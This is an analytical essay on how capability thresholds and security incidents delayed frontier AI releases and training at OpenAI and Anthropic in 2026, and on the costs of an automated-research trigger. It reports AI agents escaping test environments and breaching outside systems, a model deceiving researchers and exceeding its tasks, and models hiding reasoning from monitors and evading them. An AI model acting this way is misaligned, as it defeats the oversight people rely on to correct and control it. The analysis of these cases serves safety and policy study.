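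The case is a mixed precedent for triggered obligations. Anthropic accepted a much larger commercial sacrifice than it had with Opus 4, though no rule required it to. Without a rule, however, there was no stated condition for ending the restriction. By 9 November Anthropic had a public model in the same line, Claude Mythos 5.2. The seven months in between are not the length of a delay, because the public model was a different, later one.

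### GPT-6 Astra: from doubt to release in 27 days

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case, and the only one here in which a developer publicly stated its uncertainty and then announced a finding before release. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. It published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

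A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and turn them into working attacks, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI took 25 days to resolve its doubt about whether Astra met the threshold, and announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it did. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and gained full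 control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

This is much more direct evidence than a written plan for a biological weapon, because a model can attack a real browser in a test environment, and the attack either works or fails. Applying the threshold still required some judgement, because it refers to "many" well-protected systems and OpenAI described successes against two in the expert tests.

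### Separating the threshold from the July incident

Both the threshold and a security incident slowed OpenAI down that summer. In July, AI agents that the company was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. Astra was not one of the agents, but the response to the incident affected its training. The table lists the main events and their causes.

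| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored access case by case | Incident |
| July to August | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Incident |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements | Threshold, on doubt |
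| Until 28 August | Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Both |
| 1 September | Named Astra as Critical | Threshold, on a finding |
| 3 September | Began the rollout without the strongest cyber features | Threshold |

Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI and Fortune (2026) both link the two-week pause in reinforcement learning to the incident. The pause covered some of Astra's training. OpenAI did not give the pause's start or end date in its August posts. If it began on 20 July, when the company traced the attack to its own agents, it ended on 3 August, before the cyber warning.

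The threshold accounts for at most 27 days of the wait for a first release, from 7 August to 3 September. It accounts for all 27 only if Astra was otherwise ready on the day of the warning, which is unlikely because OpenAI was still testing it and called its results preliminary. OpenAI also never announced a target date. On 1 September it still declined to say when the broad release would come, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

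The delay was probably above zero, however. OpenAI wrote that it had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" while it strengthened its protections. Anthropic never made such a statement about Opus 4. But OpenAI's protections dealt with both misuse and unauthorised actions by the model, so the statement does not show how much of the delay came from the threshold and how much from the incident. The incident may also have caused more than two weeks of delay, because some research stayed offline until OpenAI had moved it to safer systems.

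It is impossible to say how much of the hold on the largest training run was due to the incident and how much to the possible Critical rating. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both as reasons for slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company told reporters its measures were more than a reaction to the breach. In any case, the run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold could not have delayed this version, and the run restarted six days before the rollout.

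The full lead time was also longer than 27 days. OpenAI had been improving its cyber safeguards with each launch since February, and Astra came out 210 days after GPT-5.3-Codex. As with the 87 days before Opus 4, the final period was short because much of the work was already done.

### What a rule about internal use adds

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model while it is still in development. Doubt about Astra stopped internal work as well as release, whereas unfinished misuse filters could have delayed only the release of Opus 4. As of 18 August, OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of training and evaluation jobs to more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first.

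OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the resulting procedure. The company encrypted saved versions of the model and restricted access to them. It also required Astra models to pass alignment tests before it used them internally. It limited their use for an initial period, then let staff use them more widely as coding agents. Automated monitors checked every use of Astra with tools. If they raised an urgent alarm, staff were expected to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

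Monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. Anthropic's latest weapons filters add about 1%. The two systems do different jobs, but the comparison suggests that obligations covering internal work can require far more computing power than filters on a public product.

### How much OpenAI withheld, and on what evidence

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra gradually. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme would get the model first and paying ChatGPT users would get it "in the coming days". The most advanced cyber abilities went only to a small group of testers, with a wider programme for defenders to follow.

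OpenAI judged that its safeguards were sufficient for release, and several results support it:

- Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests disguised with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In a test based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of cases when it had no production safeguards. Astra never tried.
- In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour.

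The remaining 8.5% of jailbroken requests would still have to get past separate filters. The alignment results are harder to rely on because OpenAI also found that Astra was better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating material out of its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Six days after the launch, the company added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability.

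OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical on the same day it announced its judgement that the safeguards were good enough, so it never publicly called Astra Critical while admitting that its protections fell short. The internal pause in August is stronger evidence than the Opus 4 case that a company will accept a setback because of doubt, but the pause affected only the work that did not yet comply, and OpenAI could lift it job by job.

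On 17 November, OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Both models are also rated Critical in cybersecurity. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the new Astra ran code of its choice on the target in 53.5% of attempts in an internal browser test, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions in response and accepted that the new models would be less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

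In late November OpenAI also began offering paying customers a version of GPT-6.2 for everyday chat. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that this version is also rated Critical. The rating had at first delayed internal work and restricted a launch, but within three months a model with that rating was in ordinary use in OpenAI's main product, though with tighter limits on cyber requests.

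### Training pauses that followed incidents

OpenAI stopped training again in September. It suspended training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, and disclosed this on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred the training systems from the internet before restarting.

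OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's configuration, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to the statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

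That reassurance is limited. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

A pause in training need not delay a release. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna, smaller relatives of Astra, in the week the September pause began. On 29 September, while the pause was still in force, it published a safety appendix on a new kind of agent powered by Astra. A company can keep selling finished models during a pause, which sets back models that are still months away. Outsiders who watch only release dates could easily miss the pause.

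Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had also paused outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, the riskier environments it used for reinforcement learning. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The timing suggests that incidents prompted the pauses, and Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that could have required them.

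### A release stopped by alignment tests

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan at the end of September. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). The New York Times reported that OpenAI cancelled the release because the model had not met safety standards (cited in Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*).

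OpenAI's own explanation was milder. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done. Neither account mentions a capability threshold. OpenAI had already released a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, so reaching that level again would not by itself have been a reason to cancel.

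OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in its place on 17 November. Customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an upgrade, depending on which day in October OpenAI had planned for the release. The delay applied only to the top model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers Terra, another model in the GPT-6.1 series.

It is hard to tell what standard GPT-6.2 Astra had to meet to replace GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. A similar fault was one of OpenAI's reasons for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model also showed more signs of noticing that it was being tested and was better at evading monitors in some tests. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse on all these points, but without a published pass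 mark, an alignment test gives the developer even more discretion over release timing than a capability threshold does.

### The first released model above a self-improvement threshold

GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to help build better AI systems. Neither the lighter Sol nor any of the GPT-5.6 models reached it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, lists the tests behind the rating, which include diagnosing failed experiments, writing faster code for an OpenAI chip and cutting the time needed to train a small language model. OpenAI presented the rating as a determination that Astra had reached the threshold.

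OpenAI put safeguards in place before wider internal use as well as before release. It tested the model's behaviour, strengthened the isolation of its research systems and built Control Room, a central system that monitors its models' tasks and can stop them, before letting more staff use the model for coding. It has not published how long this took. thezvi credited the company for admitting that the threshold had been reached, but doubted that the measures would be enough when they mattered most.

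The model is described as the first *externally released* one at this level, so an unreleased model, perhaps GPT-6.1 Astra, may have reached it earlier. For a threshold about research, that earlier date would be more informative than the launch date.

### The cases side by side

Capability thresholds mostly led to safeguards and restricted features, while incidents led developers to stop training. This is partly because developers can anticipate a threshold and prepare. An incident comes without warning and shows that existing protections have already failed, which makes it difficult to continue as before.

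Since the true warning times are unknown, the table gives the time from the first public warning to release.

| Case | Trigger | Public warning | What waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Biological weapons threshold, precaution | 87 days | No confirmed wait |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | High in biology, precaution | 17–46 days | No confirmed wait |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High in cybersecurity, precaution | Up to about three months | General release went ahead |
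| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cyber abilities, no formal threshold | Not known | General release |
| OpenAI training, July–August 2026 | Security incident | None | Two weeks of reinforcement learning |
| OpenAI's largest training run, until 28 August 2026 | Incident and possible Critical rating | Not applicable | Training of future Astra models |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in cybersecurity, precaution and then a finding | 27 days | Some internal work, part of the release and the strongest cyber features |
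| Anthropic training, summer 2026 | Apparently security incidents | None | Riskier training environments, for several weeks |
| OpenAI training, September 2026 | Security incident | None | 11 days of frontier training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026 | Alignment tests | None | General release, permanently |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | High in self-improvement and Critical in cybersecurity, findings | Not known for self-improvement; 77 days after the first Critical finding | Wider internal use and less restricted cyber features |

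## What a research automation trigger would do to the pace of development

OpenAI and Anthropic each declared in November 2026 that they had reached a threshold for automated AI research. Anyone who wants strict duties to follow from such a threshold can cite ASL-3 as a precedent. Anthropic set a condition in advance, had protections ready when it could no longer rule the condition out, and launched Opus 4 without any confirmed wait. Extending that experience to automated research takes four premises:

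1. Developers can specify the protections in advance.
2. They can build the protections within the warning time.
3. They notice in time that they have reached the trigger.
4. Holding back a release holds back the danger.

If all four conditions hold, a strict trigger requires developers to do some work early but delays them very little. The conditions roughly held for ASL-3, partly because Anthropic changed the insider requirement late. For automated research, the first three are doubtful and the fourth is mostly false.

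### Specifying the protections

Anthropic could describe the ASL-3 protections in advance because it knew which attackers they were meant to stop and roughly what those attackers would try. It no longer tries to do this for higher levels. In Version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic calls lists of specific controls for future models "overly rigid" and instead asks developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. It also concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough.

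Some protections are clear enough to plan for. At the research threshold, Anthropic intends to log all critical AI development work and have AI systems search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour. It recommends that the whole industry go further and ensure that even malicious employees with the highest level of access get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. Those controls would have to bind the most privileged engineers and the chief executive. In May 2025 Anthropic had excluded employees with this kind of access from the ASL-3 Security Standard, so a research automation standard would first have to solve a problem that ASL-3 left unsolved.

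Protection against misaligned models is harder to specify. Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nobody knows how large the risk is or how to reduce it, and that some of the dangers may appear only in very advanced systems and so could not be studied beforehand. Anthropic adds that once AI systems do much of the research, they may also produce much of the evidence about their own safety, and a deceptive system could tamper with it. A rule can require developers to check for tampering, but no one has shown what check would be sufficient.

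A vague standard affects timing as well as safety, because a developer can satisfy it quickly by reading it leniently or spend years trying to meet a strict reading. Anthropic's staff had already disagreed about how strictly to read the ASL-3 security standard, which was much more specific.

### Building them within the warning time

Anthropic built ASL-3 mostly from known techniques. The work consisted largely of adapting these techniques and fitting them into a running business.

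Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and quoted RAND's expectation that reaching that level will probably require help from the national security community. A company cannot remove that obstacle by hiring more engineers, because part of the lead time for security against states depends on a government.

Karnofsky similarly estimates that achieving protection from state-backed programmes within about two years would require a pause or its equivalent, such as offering models only in very limited settings.

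Neither statement is enough to determine how long a research automation standard would take. Anthropic recommends SL4 here, but RAND's remark is about the level above it, and Karnofsky gives no schedule or breakdown of the work. But no one in the dispute over the rewrite offered a faster plan. If Karnofsky is even roughly right, the lead time is more than two years, while Anthropic's public warning before ASL-3 came 87 days ahead of the launch.

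The requirement also depends on who is bound by a credible safety regime. Under Anthropic's recommendation, developers need to defend against the strongest attackers outside the regime, and those inside it need not treat one another as threats. An international agreement that covered the most capable states could therefore shorten the lead time more than any engineering project.

A developer can meet the deadline by choosing protections it knows it can build, as Anthropic did in its own plan for the threshold, but those protections may be too weak for the danger. This trade-off was smaller for ASL-3 because the filters Anthropic could build in time were also a fairly good match for the attackers it was worried about.

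### Noticing the trigger

The CBRN-3 threshold describes what a single model can do, so testers can examine the model before its release. Anthropic's test for "dramatic acceleration" concerns the speed of progress across several models, which testers can't measure by examining one model.

In its system cards of July and September 2026, Anthropic considered whether it had reached a sustained doubling. According to thezvi, the September card, for Claude Opus 5.5, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Zinner found that on 2 November Anthropic still stated in its stock market filing that it had designated none of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

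These are the main measurements from 2026:

| Published | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June | Code shipped per Anthropic engineer each quarter, compared with 2021–2025 | 8 times as much |
| August | Pace of progress in Anthropic's Risk Report, as of 15 July | Less than 2 times; METR calculated 1.97 from the private version |
| September | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude in August | 26%, up from under 1% in February |
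| September | Pace of progress in the Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times |
| 5 November | METR's estimate of the pace of progress since October 2025 | 1.9 times on benchmark scores; 1.3 to 3 times allowing for wider uncertainty |
| 10 November | Anthropic's determination | Threshold met, on expected progress |

The code figure, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, is the weakest evidence about the trigger, because engineers can ship far more code without producing better models any faster.

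The 26% figure is closer to the point but measures who leads the work, under human supervision, and not how fast it goes. Anthropic published it in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development and noted that its own models had made the ratings. A rough calculation shows how little this share alone could explain. Suppose research tasks run one after another and Claude completes its 26% instantly. The remaining 74% still takes as long as before, so the whole process becomes only

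$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. Most of a near-doubling would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead. That agrees with METR's finding, reported by The Indian Express, that much of the acceleration came from researchers using the models as assistants. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help. Progress ran at 1.9 times its old rate, and 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Whether that reaches the trigger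 depends on how much of the doubling AI must cause. Anthropic chose the easier condition, which requires AI to cause a substantial part of the doubling rather than all of it.

The disagreement about July shows how hard it is to tell when a company has crossed such a threshold. METR thought Anthropic's public figure of 1.97, just under two, understated the acceleration. It called an earlier crossing plausible, but said most of the relevant researchers in both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

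The evidence also arrives late. METR dates the steeper trend to around October 2025 and published its finding 13 months later. AI's contribution grew over those months, so Anthropic did not necessarily miss the trigger by a year. But a developer can calculate a new rate only after it has built several models at that rate. Experts did not foresee the change either. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

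Anthropic's decision to count *expected* progress is a sensible answer to this delay, but it makes the result harder to check. Zinner notes that the company did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, and it means a regulator could not rely on published data to enforce this kind of trigger.

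The definition also leaves out dependence on AI. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that a model does not meet the test if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Suppose progress from human work alone fell to half its old rate and AI made up the difference. The company would then depend on AI for half its progress, which would create opportunities for sabotage, but the model would not meet the acceleration test. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might well continue without speeding up. That makes sense for a test of runaway progress, but a rule about dependence on AI would need a different measure.

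### The research happens before the release

Delaying a model's release holds back most of the danger from biological weapons, because the novices Anthropic worries about are outside the company and cannot use an unreleased model unless someone steals it.

Automated research takes place inside the company. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that it deployed Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it had with its other frontier models. Staff used it for research, model training and security work, both with and without a human operator. Anthropic considered the risk from automated research very low at the time because it thought Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate the work.

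METR attributed the acceleration and the reported productivity gains to unreleased internal models, three of which had finished training between July and October. A rule that only blocked public releases would not have affected any of this work. Outsiders would also have had trouble seeing the need for a stricter rule because, as thezvi points out, the scores of Anthropic's public models alone can be read as showing no lasting change in the rate of progress.

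Holding back a release would keep other developers from using the model to speed up their own research and give testers more time before customers depended on it. But its developer could still use the model to build the next one. The developer might have more computing power for this because it would not be serving the model to customers, though the lost revenue would eventually limit how much it could buy.

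Anthropic's current duties for internal models mostly concern disclosure. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analysed in public. GovAI welcomes the coverage of internal models, since they can be dangerous before release. The duty gives outsiders useful information, but Anthropic can use the model during and after those 30 days.

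### What an internal trigger would have to restrict

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra during development show that a company can apply a threshold to internal work. To slow automated research, a trigger would have to cover at least some of the following:

- **Research on successors.** The new model could not design experiments, write training code or produce training data for more capable models.
- **New training runs.** The developer could not start the next large run, including later reinforcement learning, until the protections were ready.
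- **Derived models.** The same limits would apply to smaller models trained on the new model's output, which might otherwise do much of the forbidden work.

Each restriction needs exceptions, and the exceptions are hard to police. Developers want to use their best models to look for security flaws and test alignment during a delay, but software that speeds up safety experiments usually speeds up other experiments too. Allowing small-scale research causes a similar problem, because a developer can test a new training method on a small model and apply it to a large one as soon as the restriction ends.

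Anthropic has begun to test a mild version. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would not use a new frontier model to improve its successors for the first 14 days after training. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that models that Anthropic has found safe for internal use can still do safety and security research during the wait. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as release, and independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees. Without such access, nobody outside the company could tell whether a model was doing safety research or helping to build its successor.

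The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, while six of the waits that Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540 days. The real slowdown would be smaller in both cases, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

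A fixed wait has the useful property of slowing development more as generations get shorter. If the whole wait is added to the time between models, 14 days lengthens a 90-day generation by 16% and a 45-day generation by 31%. A 60-day wait would more than double the 45-day generation. Amodei calls the 14-day version a "small step towards a speed limit". It is small at the current pace, but would matter more if AI systems could produce a new generation every few weeks.

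### Delay counted in model generations

Months are a poor measure of delay when progress is speeding up, because a developer can achieve more in each month. The number of model generations that fit into the delay is more informative:

$$\text{delay in generations} = \frac{L - W}{G}$$

*L* and *W* are again the lead time and the warning time, and *G* is the time between generations. In the illustration below, the seven-month lead time comes from the interval between Anthropic's detailed ASL-3 plans and the launch of Opus 4, and the other figures are assumptions.

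| Case | Lead time | Warning time | One generation | Delay | Delay in generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 months | 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | 1.3 |
| Only model development becomes twice as fast | 7 months | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 5.5 months | 3.7 |
| Protection work also becomes twice as fast | 3.5 months | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 2 months | 1.3 |

The warning time shrinks along with the generation because the warning comes from the previous model, as it did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

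If the trigger blocks only the release, the company's internal models move 3.7 generations ahead in the second case while the first model waits. The protections may then be out of date by the time they are finished, because the company designed them for a much weaker model. If the trigger also stops training, the company instead falls 3.7 generations behind any competitor that continues at the faster pace.

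What decides between these cases is how much AI speeds up protection work compared with model development. If development becomes *s* times faster and protection work *p* times faster, then

$$\text{delay in generations} = \frac{s}{p}\cdot\frac{L}{G} - \frac{W}{G}$$

with *L*, *W* and *G* at their original values. When *s* and *p* are equal, the delay stays at 1.3 generations however fast everything becomes.

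There is some evidence that AI can speed up protection work. Anthropic can retrain a filter in under an hour, and it has automated its search for jailbreaks. It is also replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and Amodei says Claude has made this faster.

Other tasks depend on people and institutions. Anthropic gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report, and its staff had to consult hundreds of colleagues to write its first affirmative case. A laboratory trial with human volunteers takes as long as its participants need. Protection against states may also require special hardware and help from government agencies. If three of the seven months could not be shortened and the other four were halved, the lead time would be five months and the delay 3.5 months, or 2.3 generations.

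The delay would be much longer for state-level security. With a lead time of two years, which Karnofsky considers too short without a pause, the delay would be 21 months, or 7 generations at the original pace. If model development alone then became twice as fast, the delay would be 22.5 months, or 15 generations.

A six-week generation is plausible. The three internal models in METR's report finished training at most two months apart on average, although they may differ less than Anthropic's public generations do. Faster progress could also mean larger improvements at the usual intervals. The company would then keep its three months of warning, but the next model might go well past the threshold before anyone had tested it.

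### Faster preparation or a real stop

Karnofsky values a trigger mainly for the preparation it prompts. In February 2026, he wrote that he did not believe any leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. Anthropic met its Roadmap goal on finding jailbreaks 87 days early without the threat of a pause, which supports his view. But the company already had a technical approach it expected to work for that goal, and nobody has one for SL5.

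Häggström takes the opposite view, that developers close to recursive self-improvement need to stop and that slowing down leaves most of the danger in place. Part of the concern, as Rodriguez explains, is that when each model helps produce the next one sooner, developers have less time to verify that a model is safe before it starts work on its successor. More preparation does not solve this if it always takes longer than producing the next model.

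Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". By November, his company, Anthropic, had provided an example by postponing the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped the company move staff into security and monitoring and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic had also pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay.

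This suggests that slowing development can speed up protection work, because it frees the people who would otherwise be training models. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and planned to move more than 100 others. A pause can therefore shorten the lead time as well as fill the gap between lead time and warning time. However, the evidence comes only from Amodei, and a count of security issues doesn't measure how serious they were. Small-scale research continued, and six weeks is only about one generation at the faster pace in the illustration.

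The case for preparation is strong if developers can finish the protections within the warning time, as Anthropic roughly did in May 2025. If they cannot, a trigger that only encourages preparation leaves the developer free to use the model to build its successors while the protections are unfinished. Developers would then need limits on internal research or training to gain enough time. These limits have to cover the models that speed up progress the most, whether or not the company sells them, but they need not cover all work.

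If one company stops, development worldwide also slows less than that company's own work does, which is part of why Karnofsky objects to promising a stop in advance. Amodei considers a general halt impractical and undesirable, but his proposals would let regulators stop individual companies whose models fall short of the required protections. If the law applied to every leading developer in the country, none of them would fall behind a domestic rival by complying, though foreign developers could still continue.

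Developers could reduce the need for a stop by starting protection work earlier. In Version 3.4, Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter duties might be sensible. In the illustration, an alarm four months earlier would remove the delay at the original pace of development. If model development became twice as fast and protection work did not, the alarm would have to come 5.5 months earlier, or almost four generations. In November 2026, researchers at METR and Anthropic were still unsure whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold in July, so a forecast that far ahead would be hard to rely on.
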